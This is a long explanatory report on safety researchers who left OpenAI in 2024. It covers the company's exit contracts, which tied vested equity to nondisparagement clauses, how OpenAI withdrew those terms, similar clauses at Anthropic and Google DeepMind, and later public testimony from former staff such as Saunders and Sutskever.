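# Silent departures of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 and what they show about lab culture

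## Who left OpenAI in 2024 and what they said

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people, benefits all of humanity. One former employee estimated that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of such systems left during the first eight months of 2024. Several of them gave no public reason. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement could therefore explain a former employee's silence whether or not they had grave concerns.

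### The company and the team

Much of the attention fell on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual methods depend on people judging what a system produces, which stops working once the system is much smarter than they are. OpenAI set the team a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Employees outside the team worked on making current products such as ChatGPT safe.

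On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in the majority. Nearly all the staff signed a letter asking for Altman's return. He was back within days, and most of the board resigned.

Confidentiality agreements, which are common in Silicon Valley, forbid former employees to reveal a company's internal information. A nondisparagement clause also forbids them to criticize the company, even when the criticism is true and rests on public facts. *OpenAI*, a long post on the departures by the blogger thezvi, reprinted Piper's example of a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor, which would reveal no secret but could still break the clause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, avoided the nondisparagement clause by refusing to sign the exit contract, but he remained bound to confidentiality.

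### The departures in date order

| Date in 2024 | Who | Work at OpenAI | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders | Safety: Superalignment, managing a team of four | Resigned |
| 11 April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety: Superalignment | Dismissed |
| 11 April | Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research, earlier on the safety team | Dismissed |
| By 18 April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy: governance, focused on AGI risk | Resigned |
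| April | Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and legal | Left for the Institute for Law & AI |
| By mid-May | Ryan Lowe | Safety research | Left |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Safety: heads of Superalignment | Resigned |
| 14 May (notice given) | Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | Resigned |
| By late August | John Schulman, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | Safety research | Resigned |
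| October | Miles Brundage | Policy: head of AGI Readiness | Resigned |

Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. They relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what the two men had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later denied the charge. In his account, reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to board members about weak security. Whether he should be counted among the safety departures depends on whose version is right. The case for counting Izmailov is weaker, because he was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him.

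The mid-May departures were less coordinated than their timing suggests. Krueger gave notice on the same day that Sutskever and Leike announced their exits, but The Mainstream's *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency* quotes her as saying she had decided "independently". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that week and, as Quartz reported, planned to absorb its work into other research efforts. When Brundage announced his own departure in October, he said the company was also breaking up his AGI Readiness group and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024).

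People without safety roles also left. The vice president of people, the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, and the head of social impact left in the spring, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September. According to Fortune (2024), after Schulman moved to Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained, and one of them was on sabbatical.

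### First public statements

*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post that logged the events of that week, includes the line "Reasons are unclear (as usual when safety people leave OpenAI)" near the top. That was a fair description of only some of the departures.

Saunders came closest to complete silence. Some weeks after leaving, he posted on the forum LessWrong as William_S, giving only a description of his three years of work and the date of his resignation. His best-known reply is "No comment.", which thezvi reports as his answer when asked why he quit. In a mirror of the thread, however, one reader asked what had made him resign, another asked why he was posting, and "No comment." follows the second question. Some readers inferred that he had signed a contract he could not even mention, while one suggested ordinary office politics with nothing worth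 leaking. Lowe did not explain his departure either, mentioning only "a few projects" and his gratitude at having worked with Leike.

Leike's first message, on 14 May, said only "I resigned." Sutskever posted a conventional farewell the same day. He praised the company's leaders by name, said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", and said he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him personally. Readers who already believed that he had left in alarm tended to discount this as politeness or the result of pressure. They may be right, but his public statement endorsed OpenAI on the disputed question of whether it would build AGI safely.

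Kokotajlo criticised the company from the start. His profile on the same forum says he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he told Vox in May that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership. Krueger also gave her reasons. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) described her as echoing the concerns of Sutskever and Leike, although Sutskever had voiced none. This was an early example of press accounts attributing the same views to people who had said quite different things.

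Leike gave the most detailed criticism in a thread on X on 17 May, three days after his two-word notice. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and alignment for coming generations of models. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote affectionately about his colleagues, and he did not name Altman. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited the work done before the release of GPT-4 and the company's framework for assessing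 catastrophic risks, but did not address the complaint about computing power.

Researchers who left later said similar things. Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, announced his exit in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that he would miss many parts of the job and was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He complained that the race among labs forces even a company that wants to be careful to keep up with those that cut corners.

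If a silent departure means leaving without publicly giving a reason or criticising the lab, then Saunders's and Lowe's departures were silent in May 2024, and Leike's was silent for three days. Sutskever is a borderline case, because he named a new project but did not say why he could not pursue it at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and Krueger do not fit the definition. Leike and Kokotajlo, two of the most senior or best-informed critics, had spoken publicly within days of Piper's report, so describing the whole group as silent leaves out the strongest testimony available at the time.

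### How many left, and out of how many

Two counts of the departures circulated, each measured against a different group. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023), Leike said his team had "about 20-ish people" and that he expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. thezvi compared that figure of 20 with seven safety researchers who had left within six months: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Lowe. The comparison is rough, as thezvi partly conceded by noting that nobody had a full list of who should count. Kokotajlo worked on governance, outside the team, and the figure of 20 was ten months old. Counting only the five with a reported link to Superalignment gives a quarter of a team of 20, or a sixth of a team of 30. A commenter on the forum log used a firmer base, one of the team's papers, which had twelve authors. Four of them had left by mid-May,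 and the departure of Burns, the lead author, brought the total to at least five by August.

Kokotajlo gave the larger and better-known count. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of some 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left, a loss of about 47%. These numbers are one former employee's estimates, and OpenAI did not confirm them. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he could not speak to the reasons behind every resignation, and Goldman quoted none of the eight people she named as leaving later. Obsolete's *End of an Era* cited the same Fortune report for the claim that "more than half" had left, which overstates Kokotajlo's figure. It also reported that OpenAI as a whole grew from 770 employees to 1,700 in about a year. On those figures, the AGI safety staff shrank from about 4% of the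 company to about 1%.

Some turnover is normal at an AI lab. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of new hires who stayed for two years: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so OpenAI's figure overlaps with the period in question. If people leave at a steady rate, 67% retention over 24 months implies about 87.5% over eight months (0.67 to the power of 8/24). A group of 30 would then lose about four people between January and late August, whereas Kokotajlo's estimate implies that fourteen left.

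The benchmark is loose because it covers every occupation and only the first two years of employment. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that retention is hard to assess at the newer labs because they are so small and young. Resignations in a small team also cluster, since people follow a manager out or leave when a company dissolves their group. Still, a gap of ten people in a group of thirty is hard to attribute to measurement problems, and something particular to that group probably caused it.

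The researchers may have left for reasons other than alarm about safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, using figures from the firm Zeki Data, that 13 of the 29 researchers named on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper, on predicting protein structures, have since left the lab. That proportion (45%) is close to the one Kokotajlo gave, though these departures took place over about five years. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of stock in companies that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers also pointed to tighter rules on publishing research, and some prominent scientists left to found companies.

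People at OpenAI had similar motives. Sutskever's new company had raised $1 billion by September 2024, and OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million to keep them from joining him (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). O'Keefe left to become a research director. Moves to Anthropic, including Leike's and Schulman's, are ambiguous because the company was known for taking safety seriously but was also growing fast and attracting engineers of every kind.

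The quarrel over Altman may also explain the departures. Gizmodo checked an early copy of the November 2023 staff letter, with 702 signatures, and did not find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Kokotajlo or O'Keefe on it. Some may have signed later. But about 96% of the company eventually signed, and anyone who didn't had reason to expect an uncomfortable year, whatever happened to safety research.

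### Three questions inside "culture"

After reading Leike's thread, thezvi concluded that OpenAI's culture had become toxic and unwilling to take safety seriously. That conclusion combines claims that need different evidence.

The exit contract and the treatment of internal critics such as Aschenbrenner are direct evidence on whether OpenAI discouraged criticism. It could have done so even if everyone who left had gone for better pay.

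The best evidence of whether the people who left had serious safety concerns is what they said themselves. By the end of May 2024, Leike, Kokotajlo and Krueger had said they had such concerns. Saunders and most of the others had still said nothing publicly on the question.

Sincere concern does not establish that OpenAI neglected safety work. Kokotajlo's fears rested on his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI, whereas prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and the danger overhyped. Spending records would be better evidence, but in May 2024 the public had only fragments. TechCrunch, which thezvi quoted, cited a member of the Superalignment team as saying that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power, which fits Leike's complaint. But the pledge ran over four years and OpenAI had published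 no yearly schedule, so refusals in the first ten months do not by themselves show how much the team would eventually have received.

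## What the exit documents said and how OpenAI withdrew them

Whether Saunders, Lowe and the others were free to explain their departures in May 2024 depends on what they had signed. Five days after her first report on the exit contract, Piper published key documents in a second report for Vox. The pressure on departing employees came from their equity terms, which applied long before they resigned.

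### How the contract worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which often made up most of their expected earnings. Equity vests on an agreed schedule, and employees tend to think of the vested part as already theirs. At OpenAI, the equity took the form of units in a holding company. Under that company's incorporation documents, former employees who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units.

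A general release is ordinarily a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, for example over a dismissal. A commenter in a LessWrong thread that simeon_c started explained that employers normally offer extra severance money in exchange. The commenter first assumed that OpenAI could only be withholding unvested equity, but later added a correction.

An employee who read the 60-day condition would therefore have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the release OpenAI sent to leavers contained a lifelong nondisparagement clause, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Signers also promised to do nothing that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about former staff and the clause. By the post's interpretation, they had unlimited personal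 liability for any such damage, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer more than they owned. OpenAI is not known to have sued anyone on that basis, but a cautious person reading only the contract could not have ruled out a lawsuit.

The only thing signers got in exchange was to keep equity they had already earned. Anyone who later broke the agreement could lose that equity too, so the threat lasted as long as a former employee held units.

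Departing employees had little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. One employee asked for another week and was told that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another wanted two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative said that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was following the rules. Most departing employees signed. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about the documents and OpenAI's conduct. One, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

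### Equity without a buyer

One departing employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. In later documents, OpenAI dropped its warning that he could lose his units and instead threatened that without a signed release he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other chances to sell.

OpenAI could make a former employee's equity nearly worthless to them while truthfully stating that it had cancelled nothing. A Google employee can sell vested shares on any trading day, but OpenAI was a private company, so its staff had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former employees sell. If OpenAI excluded a former employee with units it valued at $2 million from every tender offer, that person would still own the units, and their stated value might even rise. But the units would produce no money unless OpenAI went public or was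 acquired, which could take many years or never happen.

The incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. Another clause let it reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Former employees told Piper that these powers made them nervous even after OpenAI began to apologise, because the company could give up one method of retaliation and keep the others.

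In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested OpenAI equity, which he described as a huge proportion of his net worth. He did not mention any pressure from OpenAI, but his position shows how much a company can influence former staff who cannot yet sell their equity.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

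Kokotajlo is the best-documented case of someone who refused to sign. In the thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed to a reader that he meant 85% of the total, not of what remained. *TIME*'s profile of Kokotajlo valued the equity at about $2 million. Together, the figures imply that he expected to be left with about $350,000, although both are rough and OpenAI's units had no market price.

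He had no particular disclosure in mind. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, but was not yet sure what he would say and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

Piper's first report described Kokotajlo's equity as surrendered, while OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's. Both can be true, because Kokotajlo gave up the equity under OpenAI's terms, and the company abandoned those terms within weeks of his departure, apparently before acting on them. No cancellation of anyone else's equity has come to light. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported Altman's claim that OpenAI never used the provision.

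That record of no cancellations is weak evidence of how well the threat worked, because a completely successful threat and one that OpenAI never meant to carry out would both produce it. A departing employee with $2 million at stake who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would follow through faced an expected loss of $200,000. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, since losing would take most of what they had. Signing required no immediate sacrifice from someone who had no plans to criticise the company. If nearly everyone reasons this way, nearly everyone signs, and the company never has to cancel anything.

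### What Altman and Kwon knew

On 18 May, the day after the first report, Altman posted an apology. He acknowledged that the exit papers had a provision on "potential equity cancellation", repeated that OpenAI had never clawed anything back, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that the company had been correcting its standard paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee who had signed could contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that "the team did catch this" about a month earlier and took the blame for how long it had lasted.

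Piper's second report tested these accounts against the signatures on the documents.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman | Loss of vested units without a general release within 60 days; discretion over tender offers |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | A reminder that leavers must sign a release within 60 days to keep their units |
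| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The nondisparagement clause and the ban on disclosing it |

Business Insider and other outlets compared the April 2023 document with Altman's claim of ignorance. All three signatures on the signature page were his. They show that he approved the terms as chief executive and was responsible for them, but not that he read them. Executives sign long legal documents based on a lawyer's summary, and if Kwon was right about 2019, the lawyers may have copied an old provision into the new papers. Altman did not sign the general release itself, and he could have known that departing staff had to sign one without knowing that OpenAI's version contained a lifelong ban on criticism.

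On the other hand, the provision was unusual, and several passages of the incorporation documents covered the company's powers over equity. Kwon's position is harder to explain than Altman's because the separation letter stated the condition in one plain sentence above Kwon's name. The timing is awkward for both men because exit papers dated 29 April 2024, which Lightcap signed, still contained the terms, although by Kwon's account the team had noticed the problem around then or somewhat earlier.

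Emails and drafts from 2019 and 2023 would be better evidence than signatures of whether Altman knew about the clauses. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without his knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology that did not address the question. Todor Markov, one of the researchers who left in 2024, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew.

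What Altman knew, though, matters less than the dispute over it might suggest for judging whether OpenAI discouraged criticism. If he knew about the policy, it was deliberate at the top. Even if he did not, OpenAI's staff held leavers to tight deadlines, and somebody responded to a refusal by drafting a second threat. Altman's inattention would not explain that threat, and Vox could not establish who had authorised it.

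### The release of May 2024

OpenAI's position shifted three times in under a week. After the report of 17 May, it told Piper only that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. In an apology the next day, Altman offered to fix individual agreements on request, but this required former employees to contact him, and some might have preferred not to tell the chief executive they were worried. On 22 May the company told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

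OpenAI sent the messages to former staff on 23 May. In one seen by CNBC, the company said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed the release. It also promised not to enforce the nondisparagement clause or a separate clause against soliciting its employees. Those terms protected Kokotajlo's equity. Few recipients announced that the clauses no longer bound them.

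OpenAI's release of former employees from nondisparagement excluded those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. There is a reason to treat these agreements differently, since each side made its promise in exchange for the other's, and a departing executive might want the company to remain bound. But people with enough bargaining power to obtain a mutual agreement were likely to be senior, and therefore to know the most. Sutskever reportedly had such an agreement. If he did, the release did not make his farewell message easier to interpret.

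Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force, so a former researcher who could now call OpenAI reckless still could not freely publish the internal test results or budgets that would support that claim.

When asked whether it had used or would use exclusion from tender offers against former staff, OpenAI replied that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This covered people who left for competitors, but not those who refused to sign or who criticised the company, and Piper called on OpenAI to promise that it would exclude nobody for either reason. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in future sales. This removed much of the practical danger, although a change of policy is easier to reverse than a change to the incorporation documents.

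Some observers doubted that the letters were binding, because the recipients had given nothing in return. California's Civil Code weakens that objection, since it makes a written release of an obligation valid even if the recipient gives nothing new in return. The wording still leaves some doubt, because a promise not to enforce a clause may not extinguish it. A former employee with unsold equity would have to be quite confident in the letter before violating the clause.

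### What the law protected

The original contract might not have survived a legal challenge. A participant in the simeon_c thread thought that taking vested equity from people who refused to sign would probably fail in court, and suggested that donors fund a lawsuit instead of compensating individuals. The strongest argument for the departing employees is that a contract requires something of value from each side, and OpenAI offered only what they already owned. The company could have answered that it had granted the equity subject to a release from the beginning, so nobody owned it unconditionally. The outcome would then have depended largely on whether an agreement to sign a "general release" could include a lifelong ban on criticism, and the ordinary meaning of the term favours the employee. OpenAI backed down before any court had to decide.

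A clause can keep people quiet even if it is legally weak. To have it declared void, a former employee would have had to pay lawyers and accept years of uncertainty over most of their savings. Seven days is also hardly enough time to find a lawyer who understands private-company equity.

Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a separation agreement cannot stop a worker from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the employer must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was therefore close to the legal minimum. The law gave less protection to someone like Leike, who complained that OpenAI had its priorities wrong, because under-resourcing a safety team is not usually illegal.

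In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards offered under US law. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process. The allegation is serious, but it concerns reports to regulators, and contracts that complied fully with the SEC's rule could still have barred former employees from speaking to journalists.

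California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, addresses the concerns of safety researchers more directly. It prohibits developers of these models from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

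SB 53 would help a Superalignment researcher who found evidence of such a danger while still employed. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it is less certain that it covers former staff. It also creates no general right to criticise an employer in public, and the 2024 contract mainly restricted public criticism by people who had already left.

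### Clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses. In July 2024 its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the clauses in June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also denied that Anthropic had ever tied them to vested equity.

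If that is accurate, an Anthropic employee who declined to sign gave up a severance payment, the usual trade, while an OpenAI employee stood to lose equity earned over years of work. Anthropic's clauses still restricted criticism, and McCandlish conceded that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. But the threat to equity made OpenAI's practice a much more severe way to discourage criticism.

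Some Google DeepMind staff accepted the clause when they started the job. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left in October 2026 over Google's military AI work and then spoke to the BBC despite a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that her example led British colleagues to check their contracts, and that some found similar wording. *The Washington Post* then reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause.

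Google's reply partly resembled OpenAI's. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reported that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticise it after leaving. Google has also dropped the post-employment ban from new contracts, but it has not rewritten the old ones as the staff have asked. OpenAI at least wrote to its former employees individually. A Google spokesperson said that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

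One of the anonymous employees argued against relying on such assurances. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, repeats the employee's remark that if the clause is unenforceable, then "the reason is to basically intimidate people". It is plausible that the clause has this effect, but the remark goes too far in claiming that this is its purpose, since companies leave old boilerplate in contracts out of inertia. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism but that "being sued by Google is different", even though her contract had no reported threat to her equity. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including by former workers, but only under conditions that a general attack on a company's military contracts may not meet. Google has not disclosed how many of its researchers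 have the clause.

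## What former staff said once they could speak

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism in their exit contracts. A few spoke out within two weeks. Others took months or spoke only when a lawyer questioned them under oath, and most of the company's former staff never spoke out. This suggests that the contract was not the only reason for their silence.

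### The count of 30 May

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong on 30 May, was the first attempt to measure the response. It listed the former staff its compilers could find and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement. Five people, or about 1%, had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from it.

The compilers took their method from the "warrant canary". US authorities can demand customer data from a telecommunications company and forbid it to mention the demand, so some companies publish a standing statement that they have never received one. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that the company has received a demand. The compilers invited former OpenAI employees to announce that they were free of the clause, since each announcement would make the silence of the others more noticeable. One commenter noted that American law makes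 it hard for the government to compel a false statement, but a private contract might require one, so a company could draft future agreements to defeat the method.

A more immediate problem was that the method works only if people who are free to speak usually say so. The 1% figure was also a poor estimate of the share who had spoken among those who could, because the list was incomplete, it counted people who had left rather than people who had signed, and only a week had passed. Garrett Baker's prediction market *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT bound* (2024) covered nine former employees with prominent jobs in AI policy, safety testing or a rival lab. Three of them (Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot) reported that they had never signed. At that rate, about 330 of the 500 would have signed, though nine prominent people are not a random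 sample.

Piper, who had broken the story, argued in the discussion that the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had confirmed this, and nobody had told her otherwise, although she had invited anonymous messages. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, she wrote, but they could get a release by asking human resources. Most of those who received the email did not immediately comment in public.

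Defenders of the survey replied that people still under the agreement could not disclose it. They were most surprised by the silence of former employees who now worked in AI policy or safety testing, because they thought an active promise not to criticise a leading lab disqualified someone from that work. Piper's evidence is stronger than the survey's because she knew who her half-dozen contacts were before the release and learned what happened to all of them, whereas the survey recorded only volunteers. However, her contacts were willing to talk to a reporter, and she excluded anyone with a mutual agreement. By her account, the people with mutual agreements included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI.

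### Why released employees stayed quiet

A commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email that lifted the promises not to criticise the company or poach its staff, but not the duty to keep the agreement itself secret. The commenter could not mention the release without revealing the agreement, and so said nothing until OpenAI gave permission. Others had received a broader message that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. The problem probably affected people hired after 2019 too, although the commenter concluded that it might not. Beth Barnes, who had held OpenAI equity and so belonged to this later group, also reported a release that covered only the two promises.

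Barnes is the head of research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. She had signed the agreement and did not think it had affected her much. She had assumed it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and as far as she could recall, the risk of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She had sold her equity the year before. She wrote that signing probably had some effect, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who kept her agreements and could be trusted with confidential information.

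Barnes thought other pressures did more to suppress criticism of labs. One was confidentiality, which covers anything a person saw inside a lab. Labs also have informal power over critics. They can become less willing to work with them, enforce confidentiality rules against them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers also want people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners. OpenAI's emails did not remove any of these pressures. They may weigh more on Barnes than on most people, since METR depends on labs for access to their models, but a large share of former safety staff work in similar jobs.

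Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed a non-disparagement agreement and been released from it, gave more ordinary reasons why former staff stayed quiet. He said some still worried about legal loopholes and retaliation, and some were still deciding what to say. Most did not want to be associated with a public controversy, and most had little desire to disparage a former employer. He suspected that some had never noticed the clause when they signed. Hilton disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

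The cases of Krueger and O'Keefe give his explanation some support. Both said the clause did not apply to them, so it cannot explain why Krueger criticised the company when she left while O'Keefe took a research job, apparently without any public complaint.

Current employees faced separate limits on what they could publish. Brundage cited these limits as one of his reasons for resigning in October 2024, five months after the release, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

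### Saunders and Sutskever

Saunders, who had answered "No comment" in the spring, signed an open letter about AI risk in early June. On 17 September 2024, seven months after resigning, he appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said he had left OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI".

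He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but said the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He added that the leaders of the Superalignment team and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

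That last claim supports Leike's complaint about computing power, but the two men are not independent witnesses, because they worked on the same team and Leike had already made his complaint public. The security claim is more useful because it describes a fault that an auditor could have checked. Saunders's urgency rested on a contestable forecast that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. But his testimony does confirm that he had serious concerns during his silence, as some forum readers had suspected.

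Sutskever stayed silent for longer, after a warm farewell that expressed confidence in the company. On 1 October 2025 lawyers questioned him under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he confirms that in 2023 he sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the board's discussions "disappear". He had also written a similar memo criticising Brockman.

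At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board's vote (Reuters), but later backtracked and signed the letter supporting Altman's return (Fortune, 2026).

Sutskever's farewell revealed none of this about his opinion of Altman, though it may have been sincere. The memo was mostly about honesty and management, and a person can distrust a chief executive while expecting the company's researchers to succeed. The vote came six months before the farewell, so he may also have changed his mind. Still, he criticised Altman publicly only when he had to answer questions in a legal case, and the May 2024 release probably did not apply to him.

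Sutskever's testimony is weaker evidence about safety than about trust. Part of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, had to go before the DSB, the board that reviewed models' safety before release. Sutskever had relied on Murati for this and had not asked Kwon, whose opinion was at issue. He testified that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. Asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed the review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

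In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a board member, published an article that criticised OpenAI. According to the deposition, Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported removing her from the board. A director has duties to a company that a former researcher does not, so his reaction is limited evidence of how OpenAI's leaders regarded public criticism from former staff. But Sutskever disapproved of Toner's public criticism even while he was privately making the case against Altman.

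### The letter and the court brief

The open letter that Saunders signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release emails. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed it, along with two people from Google DeepMind. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be neglecting the problem. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

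The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

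OpenAI had already largely conceded the first request for its own former staff. The fourth was much more demanding, because it would have let employees decide that the internal process had failed and then break confidentiality. The signers did accept that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

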